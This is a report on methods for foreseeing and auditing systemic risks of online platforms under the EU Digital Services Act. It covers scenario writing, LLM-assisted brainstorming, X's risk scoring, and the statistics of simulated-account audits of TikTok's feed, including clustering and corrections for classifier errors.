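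Kieslich and colleagues developed the method over three studies, and their work on news found that different groups had different perspectives on the impact of generative AI. In another of the studies, GPT-4 wrote pairs of stories about generative AI in the media, one set in a world with the AI Act's transparency rule and one in a world without it. Then 234 people rated the stories on severity, plausibility, magnitude and how far the harm fell on vulnerable groups. From these ratings, the researchers could estimate how much people thought the rule would help, though opinions can't show what the rule would do.

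*Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) presents the method as a complement to existing risk assessments and provides a guidebook for scientists and policymakers. It also answers possible objections, as the 2024 paper did more briefly.

Stories don't produce the standard metrics that companies and standards bodies prefer. Kieslich and colleagues accept this, and think companies would adopt such methods widely only if policymakers made them mandatory. The researchers can still count impacts, but a count shows how readily people think of a harm. If 40 people in 200 write about fake videos and one writes about the diabetic father, the first harm isn't necessarily forty times as likely as the second, or any more serious.

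The method is also expensive, because researchers have to pay many participants and then read everything they write. The 2024 paper argues that protecting people from harm need not be cheap. That is a fair demand on a large platform, but it doesn't help an outside auditor decide whether to spend a small budget on stories or on measurement.

The briefing can also influence the stories, because people who have just read about deepfakes will tend to write about deepfakes. Kieslich and colleagues recommend choosing carefully what the briefing includes. A stronger safeguard might be to give half the participants a different briefing and see which harms appear in both sets of stories.

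Finally, some marginalised groups may be unable or unwilling to take part. The paper recommends building trust, learning about a community's history and involving researchers from several cultural backgrounds. This should help, but the people hardest to recruit may also have the most unusual experiences of a platform.

### How much say affected people have

Asking people for stories gives them more influence than scenario studies usually do. Barnett and colleagues reviewed computing papers from 2015 to January 2025 and sorted them by how far participants controlled the work:

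| Level | What participants do | Papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Nothing; the researchers write and evaluate the scenarios | 3 |
| Consult | Rank options or give feedback | 21 |
| Include | Change or add to what the researchers created | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help create the scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 |
| Own | Design the process and have authority over the outcome | 5 |

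Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers at the "consult" level, whereas non-experts alone wrote them in all five at the "own" level. In one of those five, the ovaHimba, an indigenous group in Namibia and Angola, walked through their communities together and discussed what technology they wanted there. Across the whole review, non-experts wrote or helped write the scenarios in slightly under half of the papers.

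It matters who writes the scenarios. Often, participants supply ideas and experts turn them into scenarios. *Co-Creating the Future with AI* criticises this because the writing stays a "black box" to the participants, who see only the ideas and the finished scenarios. Someone who told an interviewer about the diabetic father might get back a scenario about "the quality of health information" and never learn why he was left out.

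The review contains less about finding harms than its size suggests. Only 10 of the 59 papers mainly aimed to anticipate threats and risks, including one in which software developers looked for security threats through a role-playing game. The most common aim, shared by 22 papers, was to learn about people's needs and values. The review also covers only full papers in the library of one computing society, so it leaves out most work in law, social science and futures research.

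### Simulating a brainstorm

The Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method from 1972, requires only paper and a pen. Participants write a new development in the centre of the page and ask, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" They write down the immediate consequences, ask the same question about each one, and usually stop after three rounds.

Automatic dubbing might lead people in small countries to watch more foreign videos. Local video-makers might then lose viewers and post less, and people's feeds might contain hardly anything about an upcoming national election. This would be a risk to civic discourse even though no single video did any harm, and the team could easily miss it if they asked only about the immediate effects of dubbing.

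In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in the wheel. They studied four products: a companion chatbot, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative and a still hypothetical app for arranging assisted dying. For each product they set up six "agents", copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with attitudes to AI ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic. In a pilot without these attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences had been risks.

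Each agent listed immediate, then second-order, then systemic consequences, seeing only its own earlier answers. It then sorted the systemic consequences into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The team repeated this 30 times per product. In an average run for the toy, 86 consequences were reduced to 27 distinct risks. For the griefbot, 110 were reduced to 47. After about 20 runs, hardly any new risks appeared.

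For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in the same kind of wheel individually. Without AI, the experts identified 7 to 17 distinct risks per product and the laypeople 14 to 20. When participants could ask an AI for suggestions, the experts identified 23 to 32 and the laypeople 13 to 23.

Other experts then rated the risks without knowing where they came from. They judged 93% of the agents' risks to be systemic, while seven specialists, called "domain leaders" in the study, put the figure at about 75%. The share was 12% to 43% for risks that people came up with without AI, except in one case where it was 100%, and 43% to 63% for risks that people came up with using AI. But the raters considered the risks people came up with more likely and more severe than the agents' risks.

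The agents' high score may partly reflect their style. Their instructions defined a systemic consequence, and they described risks on a large scale, such as "Judiciary systems worldwide face overload from AI avatar litigation". The raters' cards also included a definition of systemic risk, based on the AI Act rather than the DSA. A risk that sounds global is easier to call systemic, even if no one can explain how it would happen. For novelty, the agents averaged between 2.64 and 2.99 out of 5, depending on the product, which was higher than the human participants' scores but still just below the middle of the scale.

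The specialists found the lists broad, and one said that a few of the risks were new to them. They rejected some risks, including data breaches, because these could happen with any AI product, and "changes in family values", because it could mean almost anything. They also added 19 risks that the agents had missed in the toy, the griefbot and the assisted-dying app. One was that a child might tell the toy about abuse and the information would never reach the school or the police. Another was electronic waste from discarded toys, as the agents had produced no environmental risks.

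A more capable model might do better, but would probably still leave gaps. When Fröhling and colleagues tested several models, GPT-5 produced about 50% more consequences than GPT-4.1 mini, but every model produced almost no environmental ones. They compared the models on quantity, consistency, benchmark scores and cost, so the test doesn't show whether experts would have found GPT-5's ideas more useful.

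An auditor would have to rewrite most of the agents' risks before testing them. "Social fragmentation undermines collective action", for instance, describes a wider impact but names no affected person and no part of the product. The laypeople tended to describe personal harm but explain little about how it would spread, so it makes sense to combine the two. Fröhling and colleagues suggest starting with everyday experiences and working up to systemic effects, with people supplying the first ideas and agents developing them. For the dubbing feature, agents could start from the diabetic father and trace the wider effects, and a panel could strike out any step it found implausible. The study didn't test this order, because its agents went first.

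### Do these methods foresee real harms?

There is very little evidence that scenarios accurately predict harms. Barnett and colleagues recorded who wrote and evaluated the scenarios in the 59 papers they studied, but not whether any of the harms later occurred. The experts in the Futures Wheel study rated how likely the risks were, but those ratings are also guesses about the future. The *Guidebook on Scenario-Based Sociotechnical Envisioning* describes scenario writing as a way to imagine possible outcomes that can guide decisions now, and doesn't claim to aim for accurate prediction.

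Researchers also disagree about whether such methods can find really new harms. Kieslich and colleagues (2024) say that stories can identify "unknown unknowns", but Fröhling and colleagues think their own agents mostly rearrange what people have already anticipated, because language models extrapolate from past text.

The People vs Big Tech list is probably the closest to a success. It included addictive features and harmful personalisation in 2023, and in 2026 the Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok on both. But journalists had documented TikTok's rabbit holes by 2021, so the list was mostly a good summary of what people already knew.

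A proper test would be difficult. Asking a panel what might go wrong with Facebook's 2016 plan to add emoji reactions would test foresight poorly, because many experts know what happened and language models have been trained on accounts of it. It would be better to publish dated lists of risks now and compare them with the harms that come to light over the next few years. The researchers would need to define in advance what counts as a correct prediction, because otherwise a long list of vague risks would score well by luck. For example, one of the griefbot risks was that trust in digital services would deteriorate, and somebody could find evidence for that in almost any year. The researchers would also need to count the harms that were on nobody's list. Even so, if a platform read a scenario and fixed the problem, the harm would never happen and the scenario would look like a false alarm.

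These methods can help an auditor even if their predictions are inaccurate. A plausible scenario that the team didn't already have is worth considering for a test, and the test may show that it was wrong. Scenarios from the public could also matter legally, because the DSA covers foreseeable harms. If a dozen laypeople describe a harm before a feature launches, the platform will probably find it harder to argue afterwards that nobody could have foreseen it. That gives platforms a reason not to ask the public, so outside auditors may have to collect and publish the scenarios themselves.

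## How to choose which scenarios to test

An auditor who asks a panel, works through a list of design features and collects stories from the public will probably have more scenarios than there is money to test. Meßmer and Degeling expect this even when an audit covers a single systemic risk. The auditor then has to rank the scenarios. One approach is to rate each scenario's severity and probability and multiply the two numbers. Another is to sort the scenarios into a few broad groups without calculating scores.

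### What the law asks for

Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires platforms to consider the "severity and probability" of systemic risks but gives no formula for doing so. Recital 79, in the preamble, suggests considering whether the harm could affect a large number of people, whether it is irreversible, and how difficult it would be to restore the previous situation.

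All of these are about severity, so the recital is little help in estimating probability. The answers can also conflict. A misleading offer that costs two million people €5 each can be put right with refunds, while a video that persuades one person to drink bleach may affect nobody else but does harm that can't be undone. The Act doesn't settle which of these a platform should deal with first.

### The case for scores

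X (2023) published its scoring system with its first risk assessment. Staff rate probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Probability means roughly how often the harm appears on the platform, so an event that may happen yearly is "very unlikely" and one that happens daily is "almost certain". Severity combines, from most to least weight, the gravity of the harm, the number of people it reaches and how easily someone could undo it.

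Rating severity and frequency separately makes disagreements easier to resolve. If one panel member thinks a scenario is urgent and another doesn't, their ratings show whether they disagree about how bad the harm is or how often it happens, and data might settle a disagreement about frequency. Scores also work better for long lists, because sorting a hundred risks into two groups would leave dozens of ties.

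The best argument for scores is probably that they can be compared from year to year. Under Recital 85, platforms should keep their supporting documents so that later assessments can build on earlier ones and show how risks evolve. But the comparison works only if both years are scored by the same method. X (2024) reported that the risk remaining after mitigation had fallen in five areas since the previous year, including hate speech and child sexual abuse material. It attributed this partly to better controls and partly to "a more refined evaluation", so readers can't tell how much the risks actually fell. X could have avoided the problem by rescoring the previous year's risks under the new method and publishing both sets of results.

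### The case for tiers

Meßmer and Degeling sort scenarios into "high" and "normal" priority, with an optional "very high" group for long lists. They have no "low" group because they think a threat to fundamental rights should never have low priority. To assign a priority, the auditor considers how many people the harm affects, whether it is irreversible, what remedies exist and whether the platform already has mitigation measures. Meßmer and Degeling refuse to calculate risk because they think that assigning a number to something like the loss of a person's self-esteem is too subjective and "even borderline cynical", and that nobody can objectively determine how likely such a harm is.

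In one example, a recommender spreads posts about a fake medicine among a cluster of users, and a young adult with mental health problems takes it and is poisoned. This might harm few people, but the harm is irreversible, so the scenario gets high priority. In another, beauty standards in advertisements put pressure on people who already feel insecure about their bodies. This scenario gets normal priority because the standards come from society and other media spread them too. It might get high priority on a platform devoted to fashion.

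The second judgement depends on how much the platform adds to a harm that would exist anyway, a factor missing from their list. That is a sensible question, but I expect the answer to be different for many platforms.

 A magazine prints the same advertisements for every reader, whereas a platform can keep showing diet advertisements to the people who linger on them.

Putting a scenario in a "high priority" tier is also subjective, so a better argument against scores is that the ratings only put harms in order. A harm rated 4 is worse than one rated 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the ratings assumes that it is.

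Tiers don't show the auditor where to start if ten scenarios out of twelve are "high". Meßmer and Degeling's list of factors also omits probability, so a platform that followed the list literally would leave out something Article 34 requires. The platform could fix this by describing the probability in words and giving its reasons.

### A rare poisoning and a common nuisance

The ratings in this example are illustrative and don't come from any platform.

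| Scenario | Severity | Likelihood | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fake remedy recommended by the feed poisons someone | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| People scroll for half an hour longer than they meant to | 2 | 4 | 8 |

An auditor who ranks by the product and can afford only one test will study the lost half-hour and ignore the poisoning.

That result depends on the exact ratings and on the spacing of the scale. If the likelihood of the poisoning is 2 rather than 1, its score doubles to 10 and it comes first. Either rating would be hard to defend, because such poisonings are rare and a hospital may never learn what the patient had been watching. If the five levels of severity were worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 instead of 1 to 5, the harms would stay in the same order of severity, but the poisoning would score 16 even with a likelihood of 1, while the lost half-hour would still score 8.

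A rule that puts irreversible harms first, and uses the product only to rank scenarios within each group, also reverses the order, because the poisoning then comes first however unlikely it is. But a very unlikely death would also outrank a reversible harm to millions of people. And almost any harm becomes irreversible if the auditor follows its consequences far enough. Someone who stays up scrolling, for example, might crash a car the next day. It would therefore be sensible to count only the harm that the scenario itself describes, and to require some evidence for the mechanism, such as proof that the feed recommends fake remedies.

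X's 2023 system has an exception of this kind. A product of 5 is normally "low", but X raises it to "high" when the severity is 5 and the probability is 1, because crises are hard to foresee. Under that system, the poisoning in the table would be "high" and the lost half-hour "low". But if the severity of the poisoning were 4, the product would be 4 and the risk would drop three levels to "negligible". A rating of 4 is quite possible, because X's severity rating partly depends on how many people a harm reaches. A rare harm can therefore lose points under both severity and probability.

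### Risk before and after mitigation

Platforms often score a risk twice. The inherent risk is their estimate of the risk without any safeguards, and the residual risk is their estimate of what remains after their mitigation measures. X calculates the residual risk by multiplying the inherent risk by a score for the strength of its controls, from 1 for the strongest to 5 for the weakest. It then assigns each risk a priority, with critical and high residual risks in Tier 1, medium ones in Tier 2, and low and negligible ones in Tier 3.

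The table shows how X (2025) rated two areas. The words are from the 2025 assessment and the numbers from the 2023 scales, which produce the same results.

| | Public health and well-being | Gender-based violence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | Possible (3) | Likely (4) |
| Severity | High (4) | High (4) |
| Inherent risk | Medium (3 × 4 = 12, converted to 3) | High (4 × 4 = 16, converted to 4) |
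| Control strength | Defined (3) | Defined (3) |
| Residual risk | Low (3 × 3 = 9) | Medium (4 × 3 = 12) |
| Priority | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |

X's control score for well-being is the weak point. X lists measures such as a policy against encouraging self-harm, links to crisis services, and prompts that appear in certain countries when people search for suicide-related words. It rates these controls as "defined" because they are well documented and repeatable, most are proactive, and there is a process for using feedback. None of this shows that fewer people came to harm. A well-documented prompt could appear on every relevant search without changing anyone's behaviour. X says it considers effectiveness when it rates controls, but it cites no test of effectiveness for this rating.

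If the controls were one step weaker, the residual risk would be 3 × 4 = 12, which is medium, and well-being would move up to Tier 2. So whether X puts well-being in its lowest tier depends on an untested claim about mitigation.

The probability rating is also weakly supported. X writes that it found no clear correlation between some of the content it acted on and effects on public health, and that the full effects "remain unknown". It then rates the probability as "possible", but a rating of "likely" would again have put the area in Tier 2. When the evidence is this weak, reporting both tiers would be more honest than picking one.

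X's calculation may also lower the risk score twice for the same safeguards. Inherent risk is supposed to leave out safeguards, but X estimates it partly from user reports and enforcement on the live service, where moderation has already removed some harmful posts. Another problem is that a medium inherent risk combined with the weakest controls scores 15, or "high", which implies that poor safeguards are worse than none.

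X has at least published enough for outsiders to check its calculations. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), a review by a civil society organisation, criticises X for not disclosing the thresholds for its tiers. X's 2023 assessment did give numerical ranges, although they depend on undefined phrases such as "a large number of people". TikTok is harder to check because, according to ECNL, it rated its residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without substantive information about how it reached that rating.

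Internal documents show how little a mitigation measure can achieve. TikTok's 2025 assessment lists screen-time tools among its measures. Chapman and Steinberg report, from documents released in US lawsuits, that TikTok's leadership was willing to accept a 5% drop in the time that minors and excessive users spent in the app. That is about 12 minutes a day for the heaviest-using tenth of teenagers, who spent more than four hours a day in the app. According to an expert for the plaintiffs, the tools reduced minors' use in TikTok's own tests by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends.

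Chapman and Steinberg also found that often fewer than 2% of minors used the safety tools that TikTok and Meta offered. Even a tool that fully protected its users would leave the other 98% no safer. Much of this evidence is about US users, some of it is several years old, and most of the released documents support the plaintiffs' case, so it can't provide a score for the EU today. But it shows that the companies can measure whether their tools work.

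An auditor can't fill the gap with an official list, either. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together the national regulators, describes many measures that platforms have reported but declines to call any of them "best" or even "good" practice.

Meßmer and Degeling advise considering existing mitigation measures when ranking scenarios. This is risky because if an untested measure lowers a scenario's priority, the measure may never be tested. It is safer to rank scenarios by their risk before mitigation, and to give credit only for measures shown to reduce the harm in question. A scenario is a particularly good choice for an audit if its inherent risk is high and its residual risk is rated low because of an untested measure.

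### Recording the scenarios set aside

Meßmer and Degeling's template for an audit report asks how the auditors ranked their scenarios and which ones they selected. It has no entry for the others, so a reader may not be able to tell whether the auditors rejected a scenario or never thought of it. For each scenario they set aside, auditors should record:

- the full scenario, in the same five parts as the ones they tested;
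- the ratings, the reasons for them and any disagreement;
- any mitigation measure they gave credit for, with the evidence that it works;
- why they set the scenario aside;
- what would make them reconsider.

An entry for the scenario about lost sleep might read:

*Young people who use the For You feed after midnight sleep less. High priority. Not tested, because we have no access to TikTok's data on night-time use. Reconsider if a vetted researcher obtains the data.*

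A scenario can be important and still be beyond the auditor's means. Meßmer and Degeling consider money, technical expertise and the organisation's focus only after ranking the scenarios, which helps to keep importance separate from feasibility. If auditors lower a scenario's priority because it is hard to test, others with better access won't know that it needs attention. Ease of measurement should matter later, when the auditor chooses between measurements.

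Recording dated ratings before and after auditors consult affected groups would also show whether the consultation changed anything. Recital 90 says that platforms should test their assumptions with the people most affected, but the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD found that platforms often mention such consultation without showing that it changed their severity scores.

Platforms must keep the supporting documents for their risk assessments for at least three years and hand them over if the Commission or the responsible national regulator asks. Under Recital 85, these documents include information about how the platforms prepared the assessment, which arguably covers scenarios they considered and dropped. Outside auditors have no such duty, but they would benefit from keeping their records for at least as long. If a harm later occurs that they had set aside, they can check whether they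 had underestimated it or had been unable to test it.

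## Turning a scenario into a measurement

Each part of a risk scenario needs a different kind of evidence, so Meßmer and Degeling expect that auditors will usually need more than one measurement.

### Study designs and audit types

*How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela et al., 2025) classifies audits by purpose, whereas earlier reviews mostly classified them by how the auditor got the data. The review, which began at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, distinguishes four study designs.

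A risk-uncovering study reveals an unknown harm, usually after someone notices something odd. For example, users of Booking.com suspected that the site inflated low review scores, and tested this by submitting different scores. The *Wall Street Journal* investigation behind the TikTok scenario was also a risk-uncovering study.

A reverse-engineering study identifies which inputs change a system's behaviour. An auditor might run two accounts that are identical except that one lingers on sad videos. An interface design study examines how buttons, menus and defaults influence users. In one such study, researchers argued that YouTube encouraged provocative comments by putting those with the most engagement at the top. A risk-measuring study estimates how much a system contributes to a particular harm.

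A study that measures risk often relies on the other designs, and an auditor who skips them may vary the wrong thing. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, requested the data TikTok held on their simulated accounts. The watch history was almost complete, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing, apparently because the accounts had used the website rather than the app. An auditor whose accounts liked videos about depression on the website might therefore find no effect because TikTok had ignored the likes.

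The study design doesn't determine how to collect the data. Meßmer and Degeling list the main types of audit, and the table applies them to the TikTok scenario.

| Audit type | What the auditor examines | What it could show | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code and data | Source code, models, training data | Whether ranking rewards lingering on sad videos | How people use the feed |
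| Documents | Published reports, rules, leaked or court papers | What TikTok knew or promised | Whether this is still true |
| Architecture | How systems connect, and what happens when one changes | Whether a new component altered exposure | Other changes made at the same time |
| Simulated accounts | Feeds of accounts that follow a script | Whether a behaviour leads to more self-harm videos | Any effect on a person |
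| Official data interface (API) | Data the platform chooses to supply | How many such videos exist | What each user's feed contains |
| Scraping | Public pages, copied by software | The same, without TikTok's cooperation | What each user's feed contains |
| Data donation | Records of what real users saw | Exposure of actual young adults | People who don't volunteer |
| Survey | Answers from users or experts | Who is in a crisis and how they feel | How the recommender works |

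No single method covers the whole scenario. Surveys are the only direct source on how people feel, but people can be wrong about how the technology works. When researchers interviewed TikTok creators, many creators had theories about which hashtags and posting times the algorithm favoured, and the researchers had to check these against scraped data. To measure the wider impact, the auditor needs evidence such as health statistics over several years.

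The methods also differ in what they can show about causes. If a young woman donates a feed full of self-harm videos, the recommender may have recommended them unprompted, or she may have searched for them. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) calls such studies observational and contrasts them with controlled studies, which expose comparable groups to different conditions. Simulated accounts make a controlled study possible without the platform's help, because the auditor decides how each account behaves.

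### Ranking the measurements

Meßmer and Degeling rank possible measurements by detectability and difficulty. Detectability is how well a measurement can reveal the parts of the scenario. Difficulty covers cost, access, and how hard it is to get representative, reproducible results. They compare three ways of testing whether the For You feed shows too many self-harm videos to a young adult in a crisis.

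One option is to scrape TikTok's search results for terms related to self-harm over 30 days. This would give an idea of how much self-harm content TikTok carries, but not of who sees it in their feed. TikTok's staff could count the videos easily if they had already labelled them, whereas an outsider would have to label them and get around the platform's technical restrictions.

The auditor could instead create accounts with stated ages between 18 and 25, which scroll for an hour a day, pause on videos about depression and search for related topics. Meßmer and Degeling consider this more difficult than scraping, but it tests the feed itself. The accounts in their script both pause and search, so the auditor can't tell which behaviour changed the feed. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) avoided this problem by having all its accounts search on the first day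 only and varying how they watched videos afterwards.

The last option is a survey of 1,000 regular TikTok users. It could reveal harm to individuals and perhaps something about the wider impact, but young adults are hard to recruit and the relevant group may be small. Suppose one respondent in twenty, or 50 people, is in a personal crisis. If half of them say the feed makes them feel worse, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points.

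Scraping plus a survey seems inadequate for a scenario about a recommender, although Meßmer and Degeling conclude that it might be enough. TikTok could carry thousands of self-harm videos and have thousands of unhappy users without the For You feed showing those videos to those users. Simulated accounts test whether the feed does this, which scraping and surveys don't, so it would be better to begin with them and then use a survey or data donation to study real people.

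Simulated accounts have become easier to use since 2023. Jamie and colleagues used a language model to decide, video by video, whether an account should keep watching. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) paid about $50 for an AI model to label more than 5,000 videos, although the model made many mistakes.

### Deciding what counts as excessive

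The auditor should define "excessive" before collecting any data. In the TikTok scenario, "excessive" meant that the depression accounts received at least three times as many self-harm videos as the cooking accounts, and at least five per 100 videos. In Panigutti and colleagues' terms, the number of self-harm videos per 100 is the outcome, watching depression videos is the treatment, and the cooking accounts are the baseline, or control. The auditor also has to keep possible confounders, such as stated age, country and device, the same for every account.

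The definition should state whether the five is an average. The average would be five per 100 if every account saw five self-harm videos per 100, but also if one account out of twenty saw only self-harm videos and the other nineteen saw none. Those are very different findings. A second threshold could distinguish them, such as one for the share of accounts that received more than ten per 100.

A single control account isn't enough. When Mosnar and colleagues ran two accounts with identical instructions, the hashtags in their feeds were only 10% similar on average. A difference between one depression account and one cooking account could therefore easily be due to chance.

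The auditor should also check that the treatment sends the platform the intended signal. Mosnar and colleagues point out that an earlier audit may have watched the videos "of interest" for a shorter time than the rest, which would have signalled to TikTok the opposite of what the researchers intended. The study by Jamie and colleagues has a subtler problem. Its accounts needed about seven seconds to classify each video, so even an account that was avoiding a subject watched about seven seconds of each video on it.

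### How much 6,000 videos are worth

The figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose that 20 depression accounts each see 300 videos, or about 43 a day for a week. The auditor then has 6,000 videos, but those shown to the same account are not independent evidence. Once TikTok has inferred that an account likes sad videos, it will tend to recommend more of them, so each new video adds less information than the one before.

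Statisticians describe this with a within-account correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if two videos from the same account are no more alike than two from different accounts, and 1 if each account sees either only self-harm videos or none. For m videos per account, the design effect is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.05 = 15.95. The sample of 6,000 videos is therefore only as informative as about 376 independent videos (6,000 / 15.95).

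Treating the videos as independent can change the audit's conclusion. Suppose that 6% of the videos are about self-harm and the threshold is 5%. An auditor who assumed independence would report a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5.4% to 6.6%, which is entirely above the threshold. The correct interval is about 3.6% to 8.4%, so the auditor can't conclude that the feed exceeds the threshold.

Having each account watch more videos adds little information. If each of the 20 accounts watched 600 videos, the sample would be equivalent to 388 independent videos instead of 376. Using 40 accounts with 300 videos each would involve the same amount of watching, but the sample would be equivalent to 752 independent videos.

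The auditor won't know the correlation in advance, so a small pilot is worth running. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads that Jamie and colleagues published gives correlations between about 0 and 0.11 within a day's session, depending on the kind of video and how the account behaved. At a correlation of 0.01, the 6,000 videos would give as much information as about 1,500 independent ones, but at 0.11 only as much as 177. Saffari and Pierri's intervals barely changed when they allowed for clustering, but they had only three accounts for each combination of country and age, too few to reveal much about how accounts differ.

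### Correcting for labelling errors

Auditors who collect thousands of videos will usually label them with software called a classifier, and its mistakes can be larger than the effect they are looking for. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful videos it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless videos it does not flag.

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97, and 2% of videos are harmful. Among 10,000 videos, it flags 180 of the 200 harmful ones and 294 (3%) of the 9,800 harmless ones. With 474 videos flagged, the auditor would report that about 4.7% of videos are harmful, more than twice the true figure. About 62% of the flagged videos are harmless.

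Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains a standard correction, which starts from the way the reported share arises:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

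In the example, this is (0.0474 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0174 / 0.87 = 0.02, which recovers the 2%.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the classifier's errors. The same reported share would imply that 0.9% of videos were harmful if the specificity were 0.96, and 3.1% if it were 0.98. To estimate the specificity to within one percentage point, the auditor would need people to label about 1,100 harmless videos. Jamie and colleagues checked 100 videos altogether, and Saffari and Pierri checked 300.

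A weak classifier makes the corrected share less reliable. In the videos that Saffari and Pierri checked, their model caught 52 harmful videos, missed 48 and raised 24 false alarms. That is a sensitivity of 0.52 and a specificity of about 0.87, so the denominator of the formula is only 0.39. An error of one point in the reported share becomes an error of about two and a half points in the corrected share. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator is small. The correction also fails for very rare content. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, reports that the corrected count becomes meaningless when about one item in a thousand is a true case, unless specificity is almost perfect.

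A simple alternative is for people to check every flagged video. In the example, they would watch 474 videos, confirm 180 and divide by the sensitivity of 0.90 to get back to 200. The estimate then no longer depends on specificity, but someone has to watch hundreds of videos, some of them distressing. The auditor also needs a written definition of harm and a way to settle disputes, because the pairs of native speakers who labelled videos for Saffari and Pierri initially agreed on whether a video was harmful in only 80% of cases.

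If the classifier's error rates are the same in both groups of accounts, the false alarms cancel when the auditor subtracts one share from the other, but the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, gives the algebra. Jamie and colleagues rely partly on the argument that comparing two groups avoids the problem of classifier errors because the classifier makes mistakes in both.

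But this works only for differences, and the definition of "excessive" above used a ratio. Suppose 2% of the videos shown to the depression accounts are harmful, and 0.5% of those shown to the cooking accounts. The classifier flags 4.7% and 3.4%. The gap narrows only from 1.5 percentage points to 1.3, but the ratio falls from 4 to 1.4, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the depression accounts hadn't received three times as many harmful videos.

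The classifier's error rates may also differ between the groups. A depression account probably sees many videos about recovery, which are easier to mistake for harmful content than recipes are. If both groups received 0.5% harmful videos, but specificity was 0.93 for the depression accounts and 0.97 for the cooking accounts, the classifier would flag 7.4% and 3.4% of their videos. The auditor would then wrongly report that the depression accounts saw more than twice the share of harmful videos. The auditor therefore needs to hand-label a sample from each group and correct each group's rate separately.

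The final margin of error has to account for uncertainty from both clustering and labelling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to combine them in a study of reviews of scientific papers. For a feed audit, a computer would repeat three steps 10,000 times: draw a new set of accounts at random from the originals, allowing repeats; draw new values for sensitivity and specificity from their likely range; and apply the correction. The middle 95% of the results would give the interval.

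### What to fix in advance

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier TikTok audits. Some of the code was missing or incomplete, and the papers left out details such as how long accounts should watch a video. One audit had focused on a sports event that was long over. TikTok had changed too, and about one item in four was now an advertisement.

Before collecting data, the auditor should therefore write down:

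- the accounts' stated age, country and device, and whether they use the app or the website;
- how long they watch each kind of video, and what they do with advertisements and livestreams;
- the definition of a self-harm video, with examples, and the exact version of the classifier and its instructions;
- the number of accounts, the length of the test, the thresholds and the statistical method;
- what happens to the data if TikTok bans an account.

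The statistical method belongs on the list because an auditor who chose it after seeing the results could pick whichever method gave the most striking answer. Mosnar and colleagues, for example, found that location had a strong effect on feeds under a strict measure of similarity and a much weaker effect under a lenient one.

Some details have to change between tests. Hashtags go out of fashion, and a platform can ban one without reducing the harm, because users switch to another. Meßmer and Degeling warn that an audit counting hashtags would then record an improvement that hadn't happened. The auditor should keep the same rule for choosing such details, such as taking the 20 most common hashtags in a new hand-labelled sample of self-harm videos. The auditor should also recheck the classifier, because its errors will change with the content. Keeping the old videos and their labels, where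 the law allows, lets the auditor test a replacement classifier if the original is no longer available.

Auditors also have to rerun the control accounts. Suppose that TikTok announces a mitigation measure, and the share of self-harm videos shown to the depression accounts falls from 6% to 3%. If the share shown to the cooking accounts also falls, from 2% to 1%, people may just be posting fewer such videos. Lingering on sad videos still triples the share of self-harm videos a user sees.

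## Testing a feed from outside the platform

Since 2021, journalists, campaigners and academics have repeatedly tested whether TikTok's For You feed shows more sad videos to someone who lingers on them. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were the first to test this, created over 100 automated accounts, each with a fake date of birth, an IP address and interests such as yoga or extreme sports. They didn't tell TikTok these interests. The accounts only rewatched or paused on videos with related hashtags or images, according to 5Rights Foundation's *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*. *What Makes TikTok Tick* reports that the recommender identified most of the interests in less than two hours.

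The newspaper then ran dozens of accounts that gave their users' ages as 13 to 15. At one point, more than 90% of the videos in one account's feed were sexual, according to International Business Times' *How TikTok's Algorithm Traps Minors Into Sex, Drugs Video Loops*. TikTok later removed 616 videos.

Three later audits focused on mental health. Amnesty International published two of them, *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) and *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025). The third is a peer-reviewed study by Jamie and colleagues.

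| | Amnesty International, 2023 | Amnesty International, 2025 | Jamie and colleagues, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 40 automated and 3 run by hand, stated age 13, mostly in the US and Kenya | 12 automated and 3 run by hand, stated age 13, in France | 30 automated, in the US |
| Duration | About an hour a day for 10 days | 3 to 4 hours by hand; automated accounts copied part of this | 40 videos a day for 7 days |
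| Behaviour | Watch a video twice if its description contains a listed term | Watch videos about sadness or mental health twice, skip the rest | Watch mental-health videos longer, skip them, or treat all videos alike |
| Comparison | Accounts interested in pets, travel and comedy | Accounts that watched only harmless videos | The three behaviours with one another |
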